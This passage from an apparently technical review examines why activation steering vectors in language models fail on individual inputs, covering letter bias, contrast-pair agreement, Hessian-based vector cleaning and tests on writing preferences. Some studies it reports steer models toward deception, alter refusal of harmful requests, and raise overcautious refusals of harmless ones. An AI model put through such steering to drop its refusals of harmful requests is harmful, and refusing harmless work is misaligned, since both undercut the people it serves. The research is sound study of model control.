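If the model can only choose between these two answers, the probability of the target answer is σ(m), where σ is the function from the logistic probe. An m of 0 means 50%, an m of 1 means 73%, and an m of −1 means 27%. The probability would be a worse measure of steering than m, because the same change in m would change it less near 0% and 100%.

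Tan and colleagues compute m at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. Plotted against strength, these values form the propensity curve. Steerability is the slope s of the straight line that fits the curve best. For these seven strengths, the usual formula for the slope simplifies to

s = (1/7) Σ α m(α)

where the sum runs over the seven values of α. A steerability of 2 means that each unit of strength adds about 2 to the logit difference. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable: adding the vector makes the target answer less likely, and subtracting it makes the target answer more likely.

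Here are two inputs with slopes of 2 and −1.

| | m at strength −1 | m at strength 0 | m at strength 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a strength of 1, the vector raises the probability of the target answer from 27% to 73% on the first input but lowers it from 73% to 50% on the second. The average slope is positive despite the drop on the second input. Testing more strengths wouldn't reveal the drop unless one looked at the inputs separately, because the slope of the average curve always equals the average of the individual slopes.

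A vector unrelated to the behaviour would increase it on about half of the inputs and decrease it on the rest, just by chance. So if half of the inputs are anti-steerable, meaning that steering has the opposite of its intended effect on them, we can predict the direction of the effect on a given input no better than chance.

### Wrong-way steering in 40 datasets

Earlier work had mostly reported averages, but Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs in 40 datasets. Most of these datasets came from a collection that language models had written to test AI assistants for particular traits and opinions, such as narcissism or an interest in science, and each dataset in that collection has 1,000 questions. The researchers used 40% of the questions to build the steering vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer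 21.

Steerability varied widely within every behaviour and was always negative for some inputs. In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable. The best datasets, such as one on accepting a new but harmless goal, had a single cluster of inputs with high steerability. Datasets with low typical steerability more often had two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In such a dataset, the vector may strongly affect most inputs but in opposite directions, so its average effect would be close to zero.

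A badly chosen layer doesn't seem to be the cause of the poor results. Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the datasets with the worst results and found the same best layer for almost all of them. The general pattern also stayed the same when they changed the range of steering strengths.

The two models largely agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between their steerabilities. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That could mean that some behaviours are hard to steer in any model. But both models answered the same questions, so poorly written questions would also produce agreement. Tan and colleagues mention this possibility alongside two others: the behaviour may not correspond to a direction at all, or one dataset may mix several behaviours that the model represents separately. (A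 later section covers their tests with changed prompts.)

### Why balanced labels don't remove the bias

Part of the variation comes from the letter bias mentioned earlier. Even a balanced vector works better when the target answer has a particular letter. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes". These labels explained a large share of the variance in steerability in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

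Balancing the answer letters cancels a letter's contribution to the vector only if the letter adds the same amount to the difference in every pair, with opposite signs for A and B. More importantly, balancing controls what goes into the vector, not how the vector affects later layers. If the direction for a behaviour overlaps with the direction that makes the model say "B", the overlap is part of the behaviour's own contribution, so averaging does not remove it.

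Suppose each unit of steering strength raises the target answer by 0.5 relative to the other answer, and also raises B by 1 relative to A.

| | Effect of the behaviour | Effect of the letter | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer is B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Target answer is A | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Half of the questions are anti-steerable, even though the training and test data are both perfectly balanced. The letter effect vanishes in the average, so a balanced test can't detect it. The simplest check is to report steerability separately for each label, as Tan and colleagues do.

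Many models prefer one letter whatever the question. The standard correction, adding a constant to the other letter's logit, doesn't help here either. It moves the whole propensity curve up or down without changing its slope, so an anti-steerable input stays anti-steerable.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) changed what the output labels meant while keeping the task the same. Without steering, the models followed the new meanings. The steering vector's effect didn't reverse with the meanings, so part of it was tied to the literal label and not to the idea of a correct answer. The study also compared each task's vector with vectors of equal length made for other purposes. In Llama, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82, while the effects of four others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54, while three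 unrelated but structured vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A positive effect in Qwen was therefore poor evidence that the vector represented the intended task.

The letter bias may not directly affect free text, where there are no letters to choose from. But it can make a multiple-choice score overstate or understate how well a vector captures the behaviour, depending on which letters the test used.

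### Agreement among the contrast differences

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs, before steering, that a vector would be unreliable, using the activations that produce it. They used 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama-2-7B-Chat, built each vector from 250 contrast pairs and tested it on 500 questions. They call an input anti-steerable if steering at a strength of 1 lowers its logit difference. This is simpler than fitting a slope and usually gives much the same result. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

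Steering may fail on some inputs if the differences for individual pairs point in different directions. A difference of means keeps only the average of these differences, so two different sets of pairs can produce the same vector. In the next table, the differences in each set average to (3, 0), and each cosine compares one difference with that average.

| | Aligned set | Cosine | Scattered set | Cosine |
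|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (−3, 4) | −0.60 |
| Pair 2 | (4, 1) | 0.97 | (−1, −6) | −0.16 |
| Pair 3 | (3, −1) | 0.95 | (8, 6) | 0.80 |
| Pair 4 | (3, −1) | 0.95 | (8, −4) | 0.89 |
| Mean | (3, 0) | 0.94 | (3, 0) | 0.23 |

In the aligned set, adding (3, 0) to any negative activation moves it close to its positive partner. In the scattered set, adding the same vector moves the negative activations of pairs 1 and 2 away from their partners. If new questions resemble those two pairs, steering may well push their activations the wrong way. Inspecting the steering vector alone can't reveal this problem, because the vector is identical in both sets.

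Braun and colleagues found that datasets with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. As described in the previous section, Robertson and colleagues used a similar measure of agreement to choose a layer. Here it predicts which behaviours steering will work for at a fixed layer.

Braun's thesis also measures the disagreement a second way, by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. The ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way and grows as they cancel out. It is 1.06 for the aligned set above and 2.5 for the scattered one. In the real data it was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. When the differences have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly 1 divided by this ratio, so it would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in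 the least steerable. Even a good steering vector is therefore a fairly rough summary of its training pairs. Some of the scatter is presumably harmless, because questions differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour.

The differences varied in length by about the same proportion in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun concludes that the problem is mainly variation in their directions, and that the letter bias is one example. If pairs with target A and pairs with target B produce different directions, the average direction fits neither group well.

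Too little data doesn't explain the disagreement either. For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. More pairs give a more precise estimate of the average, but the pairs are scattered, so even a precise average describes them poorly.

### Separation along the vector

The other warning sign is overlap between the positive and negative activations. To measure it, Braun and colleagues reduce each activation to a single number, its position along the line through the two group means. They then compute the discriminability index:

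d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½(variance of positives + variance of negatives))

d′ is the distance between the two groups' means in units of their typical spread. If the means are 3 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 6, and with bell-shaped groups only about 0.1% of activations lie closer to the wrong mean. If the standard deviation is 3, d′ is 1 and the share is 31%. In the second case, an activation's position along the line is weak evidence of which answer it came from, so moving it along the line is less likely to change the answer.

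Datasets with higher d′ were again more steerable and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. The two measures are related but not the same. Suppose some questions start far along the line and others near its beginning, and in every pair the positive activation is exactly 3 units further along than the negative one. The differences then agree perfectly, but the positive and negative activations overlap as groups, so d′ is low.

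In the thesis, Braun also projected the activations onto directions found by LDA and by a logistic probe. On those directions, even the least steerable datasets showed almost no overlap. This is weak evidence that the model clearly represents the behaviour and that the difference of means just misses it, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations used to find the directions. Each dataset had 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions, and with that many dimensions some direction will separate almost any two groups, including random ones.

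These results are all correlations from one model and one steering method. Braun suggests that agreement, separation and reliable steering may all occur because the model represents the behaviour along a single direction. Testing this would require controlling how a model represents a behaviour, which nobody can do yet.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a different predictor. It applies the model's final scoring step to activations from an earlier layer and checks how often the correct token already ranks first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as the continent a place belongs to, this accuracy at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. With five less uniform tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. The method also needs a single correct next token,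 which a preference like "formal" doesn't have. Agreement among contrast pairs looks more widely usable for predicting how reliably a writing preference can be steered, though it is untested for most preferences.

### Seven prompt types with similar averages

Braun and colleagues used the seven prompt types mentioned earlier to try to get better vectors. The types are different combinations of appending the answer, adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and adding five worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pairs were almost at right angles.

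Their average effects were still similar, and between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations across datasets were above 0.8.

Across individual inputs, the correlations were much weaker. The vectors built from five worked examples alone had negative correlations with several other types, so they tended to work better on inputs where the others worked worse. Someone who compared only average effects would have judged these vectors interchangeable. Combining vectors, or choosing between them for each input, might reduce wrong-way steering, but the study didn't test this.

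The experiment also shows that agreement can be a poor predictor of reliability. Prompts with an instruction but no appended answer gave very consistent differences, and for most datasets a vector computed from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector, but the vectors were no more reliable. The differences were probably so consistent because every positive prompt for a behaviour contained the same instruction, which adds the same component to every difference. So it makes sense to compare agreement between behaviours that use the same kind of prompt, but not between kinds of prompt.

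Braun's thesis concludes that better training data can't fix unreliable steering. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because all seven types of training data used the same questions with different text around them. Rewriting the questions or using pairs of complete answers might still help. All the tests also used the plain question format, which may have favoured vectors built from data in that format.

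### From multiple choice to free text

Nearly everything above concerns the choice between two tokens. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people care more about free text, but they say they tested two-token choices because free text is hard to score objectively and earlier work found that results on the two usually agree. They also cite evidence that once a model has written "A" or "B", the rest of its answer tends to match, though the buried gold example in an earlier section shows that it doesn't always.

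*How Far Can You Steer?* took vectors and settings that had worked on multiple-choice questions and applied them to free-form answers. The table gives the judge's average scores for the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

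Sycophancy steering carried over well. For refusal, subtracting the vector had the intended effect, but adding it slightly lowered the score instead of raising it. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the score by about the same amount. These results are averages, so even the sycophancy result doesn't show how many individual answers moved the wrong way.

The hallucination result could come from damaged text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a judge may count the nonsense produced by strong steering as hallucination, so it also has the judge rate the answers on a second scale. *How Far Can You Steer?* removed 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended, which can't happen when the model only picks a letter.

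Some findings from multiple choice do seem to hold for free answers. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, GPT-4 rated free answers from 1 to 10. The difference of means gave the largest gap between adding and subtracting the vector on most datasets, as it had in multiple choice. This supports using the same estimator for both formats, but it doesn't show that a particular vector will be equally reliable in both.

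Counting anti-steerable inputs is also harder in free text. Even without steering, a model that samples its tokens can answer the same question more or less formally each time, and a judge may give the same answer different ratings. With only one steered and one unsteered answer per question, some of the apparent wrong-way cases will be noise. Telling real cases from noise takes several answers per question under each condition, which requires much more computation than comparing two logits.

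### The curvature analysis of 2026

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) attributes much wrong-way steering to a small part of the vector. The analysis starts from a loss L(v), the average of −log P(target token) with the vector v added. The target token is one that would begin a suitable answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, so a lower loss means better steering.

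The steering Hessian is the table of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the entries of the steering vector v, with the model's weights held fixed. A second derivative measures how fast the slope of the loss changes along a direction. Directions with very large second derivatives are called sharp, and those with very small ones are called flat.

Suppose the loss depends on two entries of the vector, v = (a, b), as

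L = −a + 10b²

Increasing a steadily improves the behaviour, while moving b in either direction makes it worse, so reversing the sign of b wouldn't help. The second derivative of the loss is 0 for a and 20 for b, which makes b the sharp direction. A steering vector of (1, 0.2) gives a loss of −0.6. Removing its sharp part leaves (1, 0), with a loss of −1. This increases the benefit of steering by two thirds, although the sharp part made up less than 4% of the squared length and the new vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the original.

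Azizi and colleagues do the same in a real model by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. This takes under two minutes per layer on one graphics processor and adds no computation when the model generates text. The removed part held 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector lost less than 3% of its length and kept a cosine above 0.974 with the original. They propose that wrong-way steering happens because later layers strongly amplify movements along sharp directions, in ways that differ from input to input.

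The tests covered sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at three layers each. Steering with only the sharp part, rescaled, had wrong-way rates of 53% to 100% across the 36 combinations of model, behavior and layer. The flat part did much better in some cases, with a rate of 0% for sentiment at one layer of Qwen.

These rates are hard to compare with those of Tan and Braun because the paper counts an input as wrong-way if the opposite token is more probable than the target token under steering, without comparing it to the unsteered model. An input could therefore count as wrong-way even if steering had improved it. Random directions had wrong-way rates of 60% to 86% in most cases, whereas a measure of change should give about 50%. A rate of 53% for a sharp direction is therefore not clear evidence that the direction reverses the behaviour.

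The paper also doesn't give wrong-way rates for the cleaned vector, the one it recommends using. It notes that single-token measures barely change after cleaning, as expected for two such similar vectors. The improvement appears in free text, where the cleaned vector had a better average score than the original in all 25 comparisons across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal.

For refusal, the averages are extreme enough to limit how many individual inputs could have been steered the wrong way. At layer 10 of Qwen, the model refused 39 of 50 harmful requests (78%) without steering, 22 (44%) with the ordinary vector and 49 (98%) with the cleaned one. The ordinary vector must therefore have turned at least 17 refusals into answers, while the cleaned vector turned at most one, so cleaning clearly reduced wrong-way steering in this case. The gain came with some unnecessary caution. In a separate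 test at a lower strength, the cleaned vector raised false refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 11%, though the ordinary vector raised them to 16%.

The results are weaker for sycophancy, where the goal was to make models correct users' misconceptions. Cleaning mostly reduced the harm that the ordinary vector did. In one test on Llama, removing five sharp directions only brought honesty back to the level of the unsteered model, and removing 25 left it lower than with the ordinary vector.

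The ordinary vectors may also have been unusually bad. Azizi and colleagues built each from only 20 contrast pairs, and Braun reports in a thesis that vectors built from 5 to 30 pairs vary widely from sample to sample. In another comparison by Azizi and colleagues, the ordinary refusal vector for Qwen already reached 92%, and cleaning the vector raised this to 100%.

Cleaning could work partly by making steering gentler. On Llama, it reduced the difference between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of 3 to 4, although it removed only 2.6% of the vector's squared length. The free-text tests used strengths of 3 and 5, which may be too strong for an ordinary vector. Comparing the cleaned vector with an ordinary one, weakened until both change the probabilities equally, would show how much of the benefit comes from removing the sharp directions. A wrong sign can't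 account for the whole difference between the two vectors, because reversing the ordinary vector at layer 10 of Qwen raised refusal only from 44% to 68%.

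## Testing the method on different preferences

Several studies have kept the steering method fixed and varied only the preference. Linear Alignment seems to help at least a little with most preferences, while steering vectors range from very effective to almost useless.

### Choosing the answer that suits the user

To test Linear Alignment on personal preferences, Gao and colleagues started with 60 real questions about technology, daily life, career planning, health and diet, and paired each with descriptions of four people who might ask it. GPT-4 used these as examples to write 1,000 more questions with four descriptions each, and then wrote an answer to suit each person. After the researchers removed questions and descriptions that were too similar, 536 questions remained.

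For each question, the test picks one of the four people at random, describes that person to the model and asks it to choose the best of the four answers. Random guessing would get 25% right. GPT-4 wrote the answers under instructions not to reuse words from the descriptions, so looking for shared words shouldn't help much.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | With Linear Alignment | Gain | Range of gains across the five domains |
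|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 66.1 | 77.2 | 11.1 | 7.1 to 16.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.1 | 67.0 | 9.9 | 9.2 to 11.6 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 59.1 | 63.7 | 4.6 | −2.0 to 6.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 53.8 | 57.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 to 6.1 |

Steered Mistral slightly outperformed ChatGPT, which scored 76.6 without steering, but GPT-4 scored 91.1. The gain from steering depended more on the model than on the domain. Steering lowered the score only for Llama2-13B-Chat in technology, from 56.2% to 54.2%, a difference of one question.

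Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The accuracies fit 48 technology questions and 548 questions in total, rather than the stated 47 and 536. Judging by its results in the five domains, Mistral's overall accuracy without steering should be 65.1%, which would raise its gain to 12 points.

The unsteered models must also have been given the description. The test picks the person at random, so a model without the description would score about 25%, and these models scored 54% to 66%. The gains are therefore improvements over prompting, which makes this better evidence for Linear Alignment than the helpfulness test, where the unsteered model had no preference prompt. The test also can't have followed the published algorithm exactly, because in that algorithm a step of zero gives the output without the prompt. Perhaps the researchers started from the prompted logits.

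However, choosing a suitable answer is much easier than writing one. Suppose a model leans towards answer A no matter who is asking, but answer B suits the current user better.

| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the description | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| With the description | 2.0 | 1.8 | A |
| With twice the description's effect | 2.0 | 2.6 | B |

The description already shifted the model towards B, but too weakly to overcome its general tendency to choose A. That tendency could come from the letter bias in the previous section or from A being a good answer for most people. Doubling the description's effect is enough to overcome the tendency, because it is the same with and without the description. Some of the gains may come from correcting tendencies like this, which might not help a model write a suitable answer.

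The two Llama chat models, which had gone through RLHF, gained the least. The fairest comparison is between Vicuna-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat, which share a base model. Vicuna, which had not gone through RLHF, gained three times as much. Gao and colleagues suspect that heavy training on general helpfulness and harmlessness makes a model less responsive to individual people, but they leave this for others to test.

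### Eight preferences in written answers

Zhang and colleagues compared Amulet with other methods, including Linear Alignment, in tests where the models had to write their answers. They used eight preferences, four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The preference prompts were short, such as a request to be as concise as possible.

Zhang and colleagues scored the answers with ArmoRM-8B, a reward model that rates several qualities. They used its rating for following instructions, which estimates how well a rater would think the answer did what the prompt asked, rather than directly measuring a property such as length. The next table shows how much each method raised this rating above the unsteered model's, averaged over the four sets of questions. Each range runs from the smallest gain among the models to the largest.

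| Preference | Prompt alone | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Concise | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Uplifting | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Creative | 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Formal | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Pleasant | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.11 |
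| Verbose | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.14 |
| Complex | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.09 |

Linear Alignment raised the average score for every preference in every model. On individual question sets, it lowered the score in only one of 128 cases (verbose answers from Qwen2-7B). So the same procedure works for many preferences, though the gains for "complex" and "verbose" are small.

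The unsteered answers scored worse for "verbose" than for "concise" in every model, at 0.28 to 0.31 compared with 0.36 to 0.43. If steering had different results for the two preferences because chat models already write long answers and have little room to become more verbose, the unsteered answers should have scored better for "verbose". Either the reward model doesn't consider the default answers verbose, or its scores aren't comparable between preferences. The tests also capped the length of answers and cut some off, which could hold back verbose answers in particular.

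Which preferences a method does best on also depends on the judge. Amulet beat the other methods more often for "concise" than for "verbose" when the reward model scored the answers, but more often for "verbose" when GPT-4o compared them, so it is safer to compare methods on the same preference than to compare results across preferences.

Amulet's biggest gains were all on Llama-3.1-8B, where its average gain was about twice that of Linear Alignment. On Qwen2-7B it did slightly worse than Linear Alignment on average. In larger models, Linear Alignment still improved "concise" more than "verbose", with gains of 0.13 and 0.04 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Results were less predictable in the smallest models. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, "verbose" gained the most of the four preferences tested, but its score fell in a Qwen model half that size.

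These results don't fit well with the idea that RLHF makes a model unresponsive. Llama2-7B-Chat gained much less than Mistral in the multiple-choice test, but here their average gains were almost the same, about 0.06. RLHF could still make a model unresponsive to the needs of particular people, which the eight general styles don't cover.

### Which writing preferences steer well

Subbiah and colleagues ran the broadest test of steering vectors on writing preferences, using the same procedure for all 36 preferences. Theirs are best-case results, because the final test used the same judge and the same kind of short questions that were used to choose the layers and strengths. Even so, some vectors barely changed the style, and others made the text incoherent. Weak effects were more common in Llama and incoherence was more common in Qwen.

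Six preferences were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective in both: rhyme, screenplay, third person, tweet style, question-and-answer structure and conditional sentences. Unrelated rankings would share only about three preferences on average in each case, so the two models' rankings are fairly similar. Exceptions included emojis, which worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia, which did so only in Llama.

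Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that are common in language models' answers and affect the whole text. They suggest it works worst for unconventional devices that matter only in certain places, such as rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines. The next table is a check on both parts of this explanation. The labels in its last two columns are rough judgements, and some are debatable.

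| Preference | How well it steers | Affects the whole text? | Common in ordinary answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | Well | Yes | Yes |
| Step-by-step structure | Well | Yes | Yes |
| Formal tone | Well | Yes | Yes |
| Informal tone | Well | Yes | Somewhat |
| Rhetorical questions | Well | No | Somewhat |
| Capitals for emphasis | Well | No | No |
| Third person | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional sentences | Poorly | No | Yes |
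| Tweet style | Poorly | Yes | No |
| Question-and-answer structure | Poorly | Yes | No |
| Screenplay | Poorly | Yes | No |
| Rhyme | Poorly | No | No |

Whether a style affects the whole text doesn't explain which of these preferences steer well, since four of the six that steer well affect the whole text and so do four of the six that steer poorly. Familiarity is a slightly better predictor, but its predictions are wrong for capitals, third person and conditional sentences.

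Another possible explanation is that steering adds the same vector at every token. This should be enough for a style that any part of the text can show independently of the rest. If the vector makes capitalised words slightly more likely everywhere, a few will appear, and it doesn't matter where. But a rhyme has to match an earlier line, a question needs an answer after it, and a screenplay alternates between names, dialogue and stage directions. These styles need different things at different points in the text, and the vector is the same at all of them. This explains most of the list, but step-by-step structure steers well even though it also needs coordination, perhaps because models write that way so often.

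How each preference was defined probably matters too. A response needed only "some words" in capitals to satisfy the judge, whereas a screenplay has to look like one throughout. Third person may instead have failed because the texts with and without it differed very little or in unhelpful ways, since a normal answer to "What makes a good cup of coffee?" is already impersonal.

Steering still works better for some preferences than others when the test conditions are more uniform. Billa compared concepts with two possible answers, using the same sentence templates and similar numbers of examples. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77, but for concepts related to odd and even numbers the increase was typically below 0.01. Billa's predictor also worked across models. Its scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had rank correlations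 of 0.85 and 0.88 with the steering effects in two larger models. A small model could therefore help to screen out concepts that steering won't affect, at least when the answer is a single token. Braun calls predicting this from a description of the behaviour alone a long-term aspiration.

### Personality compared with knowledge

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) suggest another explanation for the differences, which is that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge some roles need. They used the same procedure to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, always at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how well the answers showed each behaviour.

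| Category | Example | Average score with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 |
| Undesirable AI behaviours | Deception | 71.3 |
| Character types | Pirate | 67.1 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 |

The model had learned enough about the public figures, because it scored 89.1 for them when a prompt named the person to imitate. So if knowledge is the problem, the vector must be failing to draw out facts the model has learned. Among the formatting preferences, double spacing worked, but writing in capital letters often scored below the baseline. This may not contradict the earlier good result for capitals, because that test required the model to capitalise only some words.

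The ranking changed when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength. Character types and formatting reached the highest peaks, and personality traits peaked lower, which is nearly the opposite of the table. Only the public figures kept their place, doing worst both times. Bas and Novak acknowledge that trying other layers might also have changed the order. Steered answers had an average coherence of 49, far below the 75 that Subbiah and colleagues required, so some of the high scores may come from exaggerated or damaged text.

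### Emotions, sycophancy and personality traits

Tone and attitude are among the preferences with the best evidence for steering. Most studies use a language model to judge the results, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They built vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments and used them to steer a version of Llama-3-8B at eight strengths, including zero. A strength of around 0.15 reliably made the emotions stronger while the text remained easy to understand.

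The effect varied a lot between emotions. Steering strength accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings for disgust and 54% for fear, but only 4% for surprise (measured by partial eta squared, which leaves out variation that other measured factors explain). The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because disgust and fear had the fewest comments, 881 and 814, while surprise had 5,839. Diallo and colleagues had picked this model partly because it responded well to steering in early trials, so other models may respond less.

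Linear Alignment's largest gains in the table above were on sycophancy, which steering vectors can reduce. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on philosophical questions where the user first states an opinion. A contrastive activation addition vector built for sycophancy lowered Gemma's rate of agreeing with the user from 59.7% to 50.8%. A model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree about half the time, so the vector removed most of the agreement above that baseline.

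The Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors were made for general roles, with no data about sycophancy. Their average effect on the logit difference was 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The role vectors were almost at right angles to the purpose-built one.

Random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, and the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better than the random average. Some of the effect may therefore come from simply disturbing the model. Steering towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy, although Qwen already agreed with the user 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

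Other work suggests that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours that don't all respond to steering in the same way. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) finds that a difference-of-means vector for sycophancy represented agreement in general. With neutrally worded prompts, steering with this vector reduced agreement with correct factual statements by 30%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no direction that could be used to control whether the models give in when a user pushes back. Anyone who wants to reduce sycophancy therefore has to decide which behaviour they mean before collecting examples.

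Personality traits tend to change smoothly with steering strength. *PERSONA* tested both ends of the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and introversion, at strengths from −1 to 2. Judge models from three organisations all rated the traits as more pronounced as the strength increased. Traits that the model's training already encourages soon reached a ceiling, and traits that safety training discourages were hard to steer. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), strengthening a persona ruined the text at lower steering strengths than suppressing it did, for six personas in two models. A preference may therefore be easier to steer in one direction than in the other.

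Refusal is another behaviour that steering can change strongly.

### Five lifestyle preferences

*Steerable Chatbots* tests preferences about what a model recommends. Bo and colleagues built vectors for five of them: cost (budget or luxury), ambiance (touristy or hipster), age (children or adults), time of day (evening or morning) and cuisine (Asian or American). GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 suitable recommendations for each side of a preference, and the researchers used the weights of a logistic probe as the vector. They tested five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters on 30 real questions about topics such as restaurants, holidays and gifts.

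To measure the effect, they collected Yelp reviews that matched each side, for instance 700 to 900 positive reviews of cheap places and as many of expensive ones. A separate model turned the answers and reviews into vectors that represent their meaning. The score was then

effect = cos(answer, average luxury review) − cos(answer, average budget review)

An answer with cosines of 0.50 and 0.42 would score 0.08, and a negative score would mean the answer was closer to the budget reviews.

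All five preferences followed the steering strength in all five models, as long as the strength stayed within each model's usable range. This looks much better than the results for the 36 writing preferences, but the measure is more lenient. It counts any shift towards the right reviews, even if a reader wouldn't call the answer luxurious, whereas Subbiah and colleagues' judge rated how strongly each answer showed the style. Luxury and budget recommendations also use different words, which a vector can promote one token at a time. The score doesn't measure whether a recommended restaurant is expensive.

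### A user study with 14 people

Bo and colleagues then had 14 people use steered chatbots based on Gemma-2-9B. The participants first rated their preferences from 1 to 10. They went on to plan a gift, a holiday, a restaurant visit and meals to cook at home, using a different version of the chatbot for each task.

- Prompt: no steering, so users had to type what they wanted.
- Select: users set the strength with a slider.
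- Calibrate: before the chat, users chose between pairs of answers until the strength settled.
- Learn: the software adjusted the strength whenever a message sounded dissatisfied.

The next table shows how closely the answers followed the steering strength and the participants' own ratings, using the Yelp measure. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match.

| Version | Correlation with steering strength | Correlation with the participants' ratings |
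|---|---|---|
| Prompt | (no steering) | 0.11 |
| Select | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibrate | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learn | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The slider gave the clearest result, because the answers followed both its setting and people's stated preferences. Calibrate matched people's preferences best, but its steering strength had almost no relation to the answers, so steering probably didn't cause the match. One participant who wanted luxury gifts got a strong budget setting and kept asking for things like designer options. Such requests can make the answers match the person's preferences even when the steering pushes the other way.

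The correlations are also less certain than their significance levels suggest. The reported p-values imply that the analysis treated each conversation turn as an independent observation, but turns from the same person aren't independent.

Participants didn't rate any steered version significantly higher than Prompt for satisfaction, control or willingness to use it again, but they expected the steered versions to remember their preferences better. Everyone rated a steered version highest for future use, with six choosing Select, five Learn and three Calibrate. Each person's favourite also had higher satisfaction ratings than Prompt, but this comparison favours steering because it uses the best of three steered versions for each person. Bo and colleagues describe Prompt as a fairly weak baseline, since it didn't help people put their preferences into words.

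## Testing a stored direction on new prompts, tasks and models

Most of the vectors in the previous sections were tested on the same kind of questions that produced them. Someone who stores a vector will want to use it with other system prompts, on other tasks and perhaps in a newer model, but it may work less well in these settings.

A fair test keeps the vector, layer and steering strength unchanged and includes two comparisons in the new setting. The first is with the unsteered model, because a new prompt or task can change the behaviour on its own. The second is with a vector estimated from scratch in that setting. Without this second comparison, a weak effect could mean either that the old vector transferred badly or that no vector steers the behaviour well there.

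### Relative steerability

Tan and colleagues turn the second comparison into a ratio:

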